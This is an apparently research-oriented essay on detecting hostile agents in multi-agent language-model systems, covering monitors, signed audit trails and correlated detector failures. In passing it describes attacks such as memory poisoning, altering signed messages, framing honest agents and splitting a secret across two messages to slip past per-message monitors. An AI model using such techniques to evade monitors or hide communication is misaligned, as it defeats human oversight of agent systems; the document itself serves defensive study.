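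Looking at words also improved detection. XG-Guard's AUC ranged from 87 to almost 100 percent across 24 combinations of attack and topology, and was higher than BlindGuard's in all of them. The highlights show a reviewer where to look, but they don't establish intent, since an honest agent quoting a suspicious message to warn others would use the same words. A peer detector could also highlight words, but someone reviewing an exclusion would then have to collect the reasons from several owners.

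### Checking a message before delivery

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has already misled some of the other agents by the time G-Safeguard identifies it. Newer monitors try to limit the spread. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a conversation as a series of graphs over time, which captures how an error travels. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues) cuts individual high-risk links as well as isolating whole clusters of agents, and reports 58 percent less toxic output with GPT-4o.

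*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks messages before any agent reads them. A graph network simulates how a message would spread over several rounds. If the simulated group departs too far from the patterns of honest conversations, the monitor blocks the message. If someone altered an honest sender's message on the way, the monitor has the sender rewrite it instead. The monitor sets its threshold from the errors it makes on honest conversations, so it doesn't have to flag a fixed number of agents.

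Across four kinds of attack and four topologies, attacks succeeded an average of 34.62 percent of the time without a defence, 20.29 percent with BlindGuard, 17.36 percent with G-Safeguard and 5.37 percent with SAIGuard. The older monitors did particularly badly against poisoned memories, where G-Safeguard lowered the rate only from 51.16 to 39.65 percent. Miao and colleagues, using the same source of poisoned memories, had found that the rate fell from 26.00 to 1.67 percent in a star network. Results for these monitors evidently depend a good deal on who sets up the test.

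Shi and colleagues also ran a pilot study to show why a monitor needs to see the whole network. They attacked the tools of one agent in a group of six and compared each agent's state, represented as a vector, with its state in a normal run. No agent's state changed by more than 3.00 percent, but the combined state of the group changed by 51.78 percent.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the parts of a total nearly cancel out, a small change in one part can change the total by a large percentage. For example, 100 and −94 add up to 6, and raising the 100 by 3 percent makes the total 9, an increase of 50 percent. Vectors can cancel in the same way. The pilot shows that a combined measure can be more sensitive to an attack, but the 17-fold difference doesn't measure how much extra harm a central monitor would catch.

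### Reading an agent's internal state

The monitors described so far judge text, which a hostile agent can word to avoid detection. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) presents AcMAS, which instead examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces a response.

AcMAS takes the activation vector *h*ᵢ from the model's last layer at the end of a response. It compares this vector with a prototype μ, the average of such vectors from honest runs after scaling each to length 1:

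δᵢ = 1 − ⟨*h*ᵢ/‖*h*ᵢ‖, μ⟩.

The angle brackets stand for a measure of similarity, so δᵢ grows as the agent's state departs from normal. AcMAS flags the agent if δᵢ is above 0.12. About 50 honest runs are enough to build a good prototype. However, Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using labelled attacks, so the method still relies partly on attack examples.

They compared AcMAS with the graph-based monitors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the hostile agents and most of the agents it flags are hostile. The table shows averages over five tests.

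| Detector | Agents working in rounds | Agents working at their own pace |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The graph monitors rely on all agents finishing each round together. When agents work at their own pace, a snapshot of the network mixes new messages with old ones, which probably accounts for much of the drop. AcMAS doesn't use the graph, so timing hardly affects it. Its false positive rate was 4 to 7 percent, while G-Safeguard's was 20 to 26 percent even when the agents worked in rounds.

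AcMAS may succeed partly by detecting differences in the agents' instructions, which their activations could reflect, rather than corrupted reasoning. In the memory-poisoning example that Xu and colleagues print, the attacked agent is instructed in its system prompt to convince the others of its answer, while the honest agents are instructed in theirs to work the answer out together. A detector that relied on this difference would still catch many attacks, but it might miss an agent that had read a false document and had no hostile instructions.

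AcMAS also tries to correct the suspect rather than cut it off. It shifts the agent's activations towards the prototype, further when δᵢ is larger, and has the agent answer again. This matters when agents have different jobs. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, a group of five specialists finished 96 percent of tasks with AcMAS, 68 percent with G-Safeguard and 66 percent with BlindGuard. A task counted as finished if the group produced any final answer, right or wrong.

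All this requires access to the model's internals. An operator has that access when it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but commercial services generally return only text. Xu and colleagues argue that many real systems can meet this requirement, because companies often keep sensitive subtasks on local models to protect private data. Each base model also needs its own prototype.

AcMAS complicates the argument for a network-wide view because it assesses each agent separately, yet it outperformed monitors that analysed the whole graph. Peer detectors couldn't replace it, though, because it uses agents' activations and peers receive only their messages. The result supports having an operator with authority over every agent, even if that operator never compares agents with each other.

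### Two messages that carry nothing separately

Sometimes the information exists only in a combination of messages. Suppose a sender wants to convey a secret bit using two messages. The sender tosses a fair coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, as the first message. The second message is the same as the first if the secret is 0 and the opposite if the secret is 1.

| Secret | Coin | First message | Second message |
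|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the two messages is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever the secret is. An observer who sees only one message learns nothing about the secret, but an observer who sees both can work it out by checking whether they match. If a detector sees one message and has to flag cases where the secret is 1, it will flag cases where the secret is 0 at exactly the same rate, whatever rule it follows and however well it is trained.

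A central monitor benefits from seeing both messages only if it compares them. If it scores them one at a time and averages the results, it has no advantage over two local detectors. An ordinary agent that receives both messages can also recover the secret, so seeing the whole network isn't always necessary. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found that separate messages can all pass their checks even when the combined result is harmful.

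### The theory of decentralised detection

Engineers studied a similar problem with radar and other sensors. Classical detection theory assumed that one processor received all the measurements. In *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (1981), Tenney and Sandell analysed the case where each sensor makes its own decision. They found that the best rule for one sensor depends on the rules the others use, so designers have to choose the rules together. John Tsitsiklis later developed the theory for large numbers of sensors that send short summaries to a centre.

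A centre that holds all the raw data can do at least as well as one that receives only summaries, because it could compute every summary itself and apply the same final rule. It could also use any other rule that works better.

Suppose three agents each examine a different message from the same suspect. Two find mild signs of honesty, each twice as likely to come from an honest agent as from a hostile one. The third finds a strong warning sign, 20 times as likely to come from a hostile agent. If they share only their verdicts, the suspect passes by two votes to one. If they pool the evidence, and the three findings are independent, the evidence as a whole is 20 × ½ × ½ = 5 times as likely to come from a hostile agent. Three of the eight agents in the group are hostile, so the odds that the suspect was hostile were 3 to 5 before anyone examined the messages. The pooled evidence raises them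 to 3 to 1, a 75 percent chance.

In this case, peer detectors could match the centre by sharing their ratios instead of their verdicts, if they all reported them honestly. Sharing ratios wouldn't work in the coin example, because each message is equally likely under either secret, so both ratios are 1 and so is their product. The theory often assumes that the sensors' measurements are independent given the true state of the world. The coin messages break this assumption, because for a given secret, the first message determines the second.

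The guarantee applies to an ideal centre that uses all the data perfectly. A real monitor that reads a hundred agents' messages may overlook a detail that a local detector would catch. Agents may also have evidence that never reaches the centre. For example, an agent with access to a patient's records can recognise a false claim about that patient that a monitor couldn't detect from the conversation alone. The centre then doesn't hold all the data, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it will do better than the local detectors.

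### Who would let it read everything?

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that a monitor can see only as much as its operator controls. Suppose our eight agents belong to four companies with two agents each. A monitor run by one company can see the full records of its own two agents and any messages the other six send them. It can't see the rest of the network, so the company is back to a local view.

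The companies could agree on a shared monitor, but if some of them keep sensitive subtasks on local machines, copying those conversations to the monitor would expose what they wanted to keep local. Owners could send vectors instead of text, since the graph-based monitors work from vectors. However, a vector can still reveal much about the original text, and a hostile owner could send a false one.

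Even if all the members consent to the monitor, they have to trust whoever runs it. The operator could use its score as a pretext to exclude a competitor's agent, or choose a bad threshold, which would apply to everyone. XG-Guard's word scores and an audit afterwards would make misuse easier to discover, but wouldn't prevent it during the task. Pan and colleagues themselves warn that a deployed monitor needs to protect private data and handle false alarms carefully to avoid discrimination.

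### Several monitors with the same view

A group can monitor the whole network without depending on a single machine. Suppose three monitors each read all eight agents' messages, and the group excludes an agent when at least two of them flag it. If each monitor is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are down at once only about 0.03 percent of the time. An attacker who takes over one monitor can't single-handedly exclude an agent or protect one that the other two have flagged.

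Three monitors read a total of 24 messages per round, less than half the number read when every agent checks all the others.

If one program counts the monitors' votes, that program becomes a new single point of failure. Each honest agent can avoid this by counting the three votes itself and ignoring any sender that two monitors have flagged. The aggregator has to do the same before it accepts an answer.

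The monitors also need to judge the same record. A hostile agent could send different versions of a message to two honest monitors, causing them to disagree. Agreeing on one record is the generals' problem again, and it takes four monitors to tolerate one that is compromised. Unforgeable signatures make this easier, because two conflicting signed versions of a message expose the sender.

If different organisations run the monitors, no owner has to rely on one rival alone. But every owner then has to show its messages to several outsiders instead of one, which makes the privacy problem worse. Three monitors that run the same model would also share its weaknesses, as identical peer detectors do. Using different models would lower that risk, but the monitors would sometimes disagree about an honest agent, so the group would lose some of the consistency that made a central monitor attractive.

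## The case for signed records and an audit afterwards

Signatures can catch a sender that tells two monitors different things, but some researchers want to use them more widely, by having agents produce signed evidence of everything they do. A detector's verdict is an opinion, so the owner of an accused agent can always blame the detector. With a signature, anyone can check whether it is valid, including a customer or a rival company.

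According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, protection against tampering is the least developed feature of such records. Without that protection, a log is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. Du and Chen (2026) tested the effect of forged log entries in *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of robots and software agents. The forgeries made an innocent agent look responsible in all 450 tests with unsigned logs, but with signed records they failed the checks and didn't change the verdict.

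### PeerReview

The approach is much older than language-model agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) described a version for networks of computers with different owners. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and a few other computers act as its witnesses. The witnesses regularly fetch the log, feed the recorded inputs into a correct copy of the computer's software and compare the outputs with those in the log. If the outputs differ, the witnesses have proof of a fault that any other computer can verify.

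Witnesses treat a silent computer only as a suspect, because its messages may just be late, and it can clear itself by responding. Even if all of a computer's witnesses are faulty, they can't produce a valid proof against it unless it broke the rules. But they can hide its faults, so catching every fault requires at least one honest witness for each faulty computer.

In a test on an email network, three faulty computers denied having a stored item, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. But file servers with two witnesses each could handle only about a third of their usual load, because every server also had to check two others by repeating their work.

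Repeating the work is harder with language models. PeerReview needs software that always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and the company hosting the model may change it. PeerReview also checks only whether a computer followed its rules. As Haeberlen and colleagues point out, a faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a heavy gale, and its messages alone wouldn't reveal the error.

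### Signatures and hashes

The Verified Execution Trace, which Laws and Lazou proposed in November 2026, keeps the tamper-evident log but replaces the repeated work with a language model's judgement. It is designed for tasks in which each agent does the part it can and hands the rest to another agent of its choice. The user first signs the request, a deadline and a list of allowed agents.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Laws and Lazou use SHA-256, whose hashes are 256 bits long. Changing one word of the message produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash.

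Each agent signs a message by using a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from the message's hash. Anyone can look up the agent's public key and use it to check that the signature matches the message, but they can't use it to create new signatures.

At step *i*, the agent sends the message

*m*ᵢ = (task number, time, *i*, deadline, sender, receiver, work done, work left, allowed agents, *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁))

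with the signature

σᵢ = Sign(*H*(*m*ᵢ)).

*H* is the hash function, so the last item in the message is the hash of the previous message. That message contains the hash of the one before it, and so on back to the user's request. Each agent adds its signed message to the trace and passes the whole trace on.

Laws and Lazou found that the added time was negligible compared with the model calls, which took most of the roughly 45 seconds gpt-6.1-sol needed for a task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that similar hash-chained logs add a median delay of about 48 microseconds per event, plus 512 bytes of storage.

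### One altered step in a three-agent task

Suppose a user wants the fastest open route for a lorry. Agent 1 has the road reports, agent 2 has the journey times and agent 3 chooses the route. The table shows an honest run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Message | Signed by | Sent to | Content | Hash of previous message | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User | Agent 1 | Find the fastest open route | None | 4c1e |
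| 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | The bridge is closed | 4c1e | 9a07 |
| 2 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Bridge 20 minutes, tunnel 35 | 9a07 | d2f5 |
| 3 | Agent 3 | User | Take the tunnel | d2f5 | 71b8 |

Suppose agent 2 is hostile and changes agent 1's message to "The bridge is open" before passing on the trace. The altered message has a different hash, e630.

Two checks now fail. Agent 1's signature matches 9a07 but not e630, and message 2 still gives 9a07 as the previous message's hash. Agent 2 could write e630 in message 2 before signing it, but it can't produce a valid signature for message 1 without agent 1's private key.

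If agent 3 uses full-trace verification, it checks every signature and hash so far, notices the alteration and rejects the trace. Sender verification does fewer checks. It covers agent 2's signature and the user's original request but not message 1, so agent 3 would accept the false report and send the lorry to a closed bridge. The alteration would then be found only in an audit. Laws and Lazou recommend full-trace verification because the extra checks take so little time.

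An auditor can also detect missing steps, steps in the wrong order, missed deadlines and agents that weren't on the user's list.

### Why a broken link implicates two agents

Suppose agent 3 rejects the trace and shows it to an auditor. Agent 1 can supply its original message with a valid signature, which proves that it reported the bridge as closed but not who changed the report. Agent 2 may have sent an altered copy, or agent 3 may have received an unaltered copy, changed it and accused agent 2. If message 2 contains the correct hash, 9a07, the evidence is the same in both cases, and only a trusted observer of the exchange could tell which one happened.

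Laws and Lazou therefore blame both agents. They prove that at least one of the two is hostile, assuming the network delivers messages undamaged.

An auditor could sometimes do better than this rule. If agent 2 wrote e630 into message 2, it signed a reference to a message that agent 1 never signed. An honest agent would have checked agent 1's signature first and could produce it on request. If agent 2 can't, the auditor has good reason to blame agent 2 alone. The protocol already assigns blame to a single agent when that agent signs two different messages for the same step of the same task, because an honest agent never does that.

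An agent can also stop a task by doing nothing. If the deadline passes without a result, the auditor asks all the agents for their traces and takes the longest valid one. It then blames both the last sender in that trace and the intended receiver, because the receiver may have dropped the task or the sender may never have handed it over.

Laws and Lazou expect a reputation system to distinguish the two suspects over time. In a team of four, a hostile agent that has three disputes with each of its partners has nine on its record, while each partner has three. But if it has all nine disputes with the same partner, both have nine. If the group excluded everyone involved in a dispute, a hostile agent could get an honest one excluded along with itself.

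### What the signatures can't prove

Agent 2 could have written in its own message that the bridge had just reopened, without altering anyone else's. Every signature and hash would then be valid. The trace would prove that agent 2 made the statement, at what point in the sequence of steps, and to whom, but not that the statement was true.

Better records make some false statements easier to expose. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes a layer between an agent and its tools that signs a receipt for every tool call, with hashes of the input and the result. An agent that claimed to have run a test would then need a receipt for it. Receipts don't help when an agent misreports a fact that only it can see.

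Signatures also don't show who controlled an agent. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents with different owners, a protected part of the computer holds the private key, so an attacker who takes over the model can't rewrite earlier entries. But the attacker can still make the agent produce new statements with valid signatures.

Du and Chen proved that if honest agents sometimes make mistakes, no set of rules about their conduct lets an auditor with only the record both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. To do both, the auditor would have to work out the right answer itself.

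### The damage from one hostile agent

Laws and Lazou tested teams of four agents on HiddenBench, a set of problems that no agent can solve alone because each holds only some of the clues. They ran 20 problems five times each and picked the hostile agent at random. The agents used either the proprietary model gpt-6.1-sol or the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows the range across attacks, before any defence, in runs where the task reached the hostile agent.

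| Kind of harm | Measure | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Normally solved tasks that failed | 43–100% | 56–100% |
| Delay | Running time compared with normal | 1.3–2.7 times | 1.4–3.2 times |
| Cost | Input tokens compared with normal | 3.5–7.7 times | 1.5–4.1 times |
| Leaks | Relevant past tasks extracted | 93–94% | 55% |

With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached the hostile agent in 63 to 74 percent of runs, depending on the attack. An attack that succeeded whenever the task reached that agent therefore ruined about 70 percent of the tasks that the team would normally have solved. The Qwen figures for wrong answers are less certain, because the honest team succeeded in only 38 of 100 runs and the task would have reached the hostile agent in at most about 25 of those.

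Qwen leaked fewer stored tasks than gpt-6.1-sol, mainly because it refused more of the requests for them. When it complied, it gave away about as many as gpt-6.1-sol did. Attempts to obtain an agent's private instructions recovered 33 percent of the text from Qwen and 1 percent from gpt-6.1-sol.

### How well the auditor found the culprit

After the signature checks, the auditor removes the cryptographic data and gives a language model a summary of each step: the work the agent received, the part it kept, its result and what it passed on. The summary also includes the number of steps and the total time. The model must then name the hostile agent and give a reason. Laws and Lazou used gpt-6.1-sol for the audit, on traces from teams running the same model.

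Recall was the share of cases in which the blamed agents included the culprit. For precision, each success was divided by the number of agents blamed, so blaming two agents scored 50 percent if one of them was guilty.

| Attacks | How the audit works | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that altered text someone else had signed | Signature and hash checks during the task | 100% | 50% |
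| Nine that followed the protocol | Language model after the task, about 3.3 seconds | 97% | 97% |
| All thirteen | Both | 98% | 83% |

The overall precision of 83 percent is an average of two different results. The language model flagged one agent and was usually right, while the signature checks always flagged a pair of agents.

Of all the attacks, false intermediate results were the hardest to trace, and the auditor found the culprit in 83 percent of those cases. This is probably because the agents held different clues, and the trace didn't show which clues each one really had.

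The auditor's recall depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Across seven of the attacks, recall was 64 percent with a general prompt to identify which agent had made a mistake, and 96 percent with a prompt that described an adversary and the three kinds of harm it might intend. For one attack that tried to extract stored information, recall rose from 14 to 100 percent. A leak can leave the final answer correct, so an auditor looking for mistakes can easily miss it.

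These are strong results, but the test made the auditor's job easier in several ways. With four agents, a random guess is right at least a quarter of the time. Hostile agents didn't collude, so no partner could cover for the culprit or support a false accusation. The attacks also weren't designed to fool this auditor. A hostile agent that expected an audit could write its messages to mislead the auditor, or try prompt injection.

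### An auditor that always names someone

Laws and Lazou told the auditor in its prompt that exactly one agent was an adversary and that it had to pick one even if none looked obviously malicious. They didn't measure how often it would accuse an honest agent in a group with no adversary, but an auditor that obeyed this prompt would do so every time.

They argue that a user needs to call the auditor only when something seems wrong. But honest groups also make mistakes. Without an adversary, the team using gpt-6.1-sol got 91 percent of answers right. If a user had requested an audit after every wrong answer, the auditor would have accused an honest agent in about nine out of a hundred tasks. With Qwen agents, which got 38 percent right, the auditor would have accused an honest agent in 62 out of a hundred.

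An auditor may blame an innocent agent even when it is allowed to answer "nobody". Du and Chen gave language models 300 simulated accidents in which no agent was to blame, with a prompt that explicitly offered "NONE" as an answer. The models named a culprit in every run. Their main model was Qwen2.5-72B, which is much older than gpt-6.1-sol, so a newer auditor might be less likely to do this. That would be easy to test, since Laws and Lazou already had runs without an adversary.

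Audita avoids these false accusations by requiring more evidence, and it classified no agent as culpable in the 300 accidents. Its operator registers each agent's duties in advance, such as issuing a halt order before a worker enters a machine's area. Audita classifies an agent as culpable only if its own signed conduct broke a duty and a rerun without that conduct shows a lower risk of harm.

Audita also withstood attempts by hostile agents with valid keys to frame an innocent one. In 600 incidents, the hostile agents made the innocent agent's message a real cause of the harm, for example by acting badly only when that message arrived. Audita recorded the innocent agent as involved but never as culpable, because that agent had broken no duty.

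This caution limits where Audita can be used. It needs to rerun the incident, and a rerun is exact only if the models and settings are fixed. When Du and Chen applied a reduced version to 184 old logs that they couldn't rerun, it identified the right agent in 41 percent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 percent for language-model judges. The agents in the simulated accidents also had clear duties, whereas an open-ended research task might have few rules that an agent could break.

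### Does a trusted auditor bring back the centre?

Laws and Lazou assume a trusted auditor, but that auditor isn't a central monitor for the signature checks, because any user with the public keys can run them on an ordinary computer. Two people with the same trace will get the same result, so users would soon catch a dishonest auditor who called a valid signature false.

The language model's verdict does require trust, because two auditors with different models or prompts may name different agents, and neither can prove the other wrong. The user can at least ask several auditors, since they can all examine the same signed trace. PeerReview takes this approach with its witnesses.

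The agents could also act as auditors. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) describes a single judge as a single point of failure and has each agent vote privately on what caused a problem. When the agents assessed the session independently before voting, they beat a single language-model judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50 percentage points. When they read one another's assessments first, they tended to blame the same culprit, often wrongly. The tests involved faults rather than hostile agents, and a hostile agent would also get a vote.

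This approach still has some central parts. Everyone relies on a shared directory that links each public key to an agent, and whoever controls it could substitute a false key. To investigate an unfinished task, the auditor also has to collect traces from all the agents, and hostile ones may refuse to provide them. But if an auditor goes offline, the task can continue, and someone else can examine the record later.

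The delay matters most when a fault can't be undone. Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone isn't sufficient for such faults, such as a cash machine paying out money or the deletion of every copy of a file. The same is true of leaked information. Full-trace verification stopped four of the thirteen attacks during the task, but rejecting a message also halts the work unless the group has a way to restart it.

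### If someone can forge a signature

All of this evidence is reliable only if nobody can forge another agent's signature. Laws and Lazou used a signature scheme called Ed25519, as did Du and Chen. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat to this cryptography, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to newer methods.

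It is unclear whether Ed25519 is among the affected schemes. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from the agency's wording that Ed25519 is probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident because earlier guidance already preferred other schemes. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that a scheme isn't insecure just because it is missing from the agency's approved list.

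The Verified Execution Trace can use any secure signature scheme, so developers could replace Ed25519 without redesigning the protocol. Old records would be harder to protect. If forging became practical next year, an agent accused over this year's work could claim that someone had forged its signature since then. Audita offers some protection because it regularly combines its records into a single hash and gives copies of the hash to several parties. Someone who later learned to forge signatures still couldn't change those records without producing a hash that differs from the copies.

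## Do many detectors fail independently?

If someone learned to forge Ed25519 signatures, every agent that used the scheme would be exposed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness. The argument for peer detectors depends on such failures being rare.

### Five detectors and one attack

In the usual group, five honest agents choose B and three hostile ones argue for C. Suppose each honest agent's detector misses the attack with probability 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a detector catches either all of the hostile agents' messages or none of them, that an honest agent is misled whenever its detector misses the attack, and that no detector flags an honest agent.

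The attack then misleads 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 agents on average. The average is the same if all five agents share one detector, because the attack gets past it a tenth of the time and misleads all five. Using five detectors instead of one only changes whether the agents are misled separately or together.

Suppose five detectors each miss 10 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, all five miss the same attack with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 attacks. Now suppose half of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as a style of argument that none of them recognises. Then at least 5 percent of attacks get past all five, about 5,000 times as many as if the detectors failed independently.

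The last column of the table applies both to five detectors that always miss together and to one central monitor that fails with probability 0.1.

| Agents that the attack misleads | Independent misses | Half of misses shared | All misses shared, or one central monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Exactly one | 32.8% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Two or more | 8.1% | 7.4% | 10.0% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
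| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

If the hostile agents keep their votes, one misled agent ties the vote at four each, and two give C the majority. With five independent detectors, C wins in 8.1 percent of attacks and ties in another 32.8 percent. If a coin toss settles ties, C wins 24.5 percent of the time. With a central monitor, C wins in 10 percent of attacks and there are no ties. The central monitor does better here, even though the peer detectors are perfectly independent, because the vote is so close that a single miss can lead the group to choose C.

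The comparison reverses if the aggregator discards the hostile agents' votes. C then needs three misled agents, which happens in 0.9 percent of attacks with independent detectors and 10 percent with a central monitor. But if half the misses are shared, the figure for peer detectors rises to 5.1 percent, which removes much of their advantage.

Much of that advantage comes from combining verdicts, which also works with detectors outside the agents. Suppose five independent monitors outside the group each read every message, and honest agents ignore any sender that at least three monitors flag. The attack gets through only if three or more monitors miss it, and the probability of that is again 0.9 percent. The hostile votes no longer matter, because B still wins by five to three.

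The agents could combine their own verdicts in the same way, but the hostile agents would then vote too. The group would have to require at least four flags out of eight to exclude an agent, because otherwise the three hostile agents could exclude an honest one by themselves. The hostile agents won't flag each other, so at least four of the five honest detectors would have to catch the attack. Fewer than four would catch it 8.1 percent of the time.

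Some of the assumptions favour the central monitor. If an agent that reads the hostile messages believes them only half the time, and a coin still settles ties, C wins 12.4 percent of the time against independent peer detectors and 8.9 percent against the central monitor, a much smaller gap. The central monitor's 10 percent also has to cover crashes and takeovers, not just ordinary misses. But an operator may be able to afford a larger, more accurate model for one monitor than for five detectors.

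### Copies of one scorer

SentinelNet is closer to the last column of the table than to the first, because every sentinel runs the same trained scorer. In the first round, the sentinels all give the scorer the same question and messages, so they should get the same scores. Later, their results can differ slightly because each sentinel writes its own summary of the debate. The simplest test of independence would be to count how often the sentinels disagreed, but Feng and Pan don't report this.

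SentinelNet's false negative rate of 9 to 14 percent is close to the 10 percent in the example. If its sentinels nearly always agree, five protect the group about as well as one, except when a machine crashes or an attacker takes over an agent.

A deliberate attacker makes this worse, because a type of argument that the scorer rates highly will work on every agent, and again on the next question. If the five detectors were different, the argument would have to get past at least two of them to win the vote outright.

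### Programs that different people wrote

Would separately built detectors do better? Software engineers asked a similar question about N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and a vote among the programs picks the output. The vote corrects a mistake only if most of the programs avoid it.

The classic test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million more.

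The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But at least two failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 of those tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of such tests would have been less than one.

A shared education doesn't explain the common faults, because in the preliminary analysis each of them turned up at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the other two can be on the same side of the point where the angle is measured or on opposite sides. Knight and Leveson suggest, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder,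 so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. The same could happen with detectors if some false arguments are hard for any of them to recognise.

AI programmers also make the same mistakes as each other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written with different combinations of five coding tools, various models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

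Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 tests for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 tests, whereas the other 47 averaged 173. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest failed an average of about 416 tests.

That last figure is so high because many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. They used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, and a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. A group of detectors could likewise outvote one poor detector, but would still miss a hostile agent that most of them miss.

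### Errors that language models share

Detectors built on language models may make the same mistakes because the models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so upgrading every detector to a better model could make their errors more similar.

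This matters most when agents vote on answers, because a wrong answer can collect several votes without any agent persuading another. It is less direct evidence about detectors, which only pass or flag an agent. Two detectors that misjudge the same agent necessarily agree, so the important question is how often they misjudge the same agent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families. They had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

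*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation).

By this measure, nine model judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five are worth nearly two, and adding more judges can't raise the total above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. On a second set of sentences, the majority vote was right 77.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.2 percent for the best model.

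Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people were divided. But that probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, because it was almost as high on a different task with only two possible answers.

In the earlier table, the column for half-shared misses corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between any two detectors. If the correlation were 0.39, as it was for Kohli's judges, and came from a single common cause, 4.4 percent of attacks would get past three or more of the five detectors, about five times as many as if the detectors were independent.

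Correlations between pairs of detectors don't determine how often all the detectors in a group fail together. Suppose three detectors each miss half of all attacks, and any two of them both miss a quarter, just as independent detectors would. The share of attacks that all three miss could be zero, or it could be a quarter if the third misses every attack that the first two both miss. If the detectors were independent, it would be an eighth.

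Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair had predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is a good reason to test all of a group's detectors on the same attacks instead of comparing them two at a time.

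On medical questions, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) similarly reports that many of the high-risk errors in groups of three models were unanimous, so checking for disagreement between the models would not have caught them.

None of these experiments measured detectors facing hostile agents, so they can't be used to estimate how correlated detector failures would be in SentinelNet or any other defence. Claims of rarer joint failures need larger tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low. Even the modest claim that five detectors jointly miss at most one attack in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attacks without a joint miss to establish with 95 percent confidence.

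It is much easier to find out whether shared misses are common. Over 300 attacks, three or more of the five detectors would miss the same attack about 3 times if they failed independently, and about 15 times if half their misses were shared.

### One file on every Cloudflare machine

Detectors in different places can also fail together because they receive the same update. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, uses a machine-learning model across its worldwide network to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model relies on a file listing the features to consider, and Cloudflare sends a new version of that file to the whole network every few minutes.

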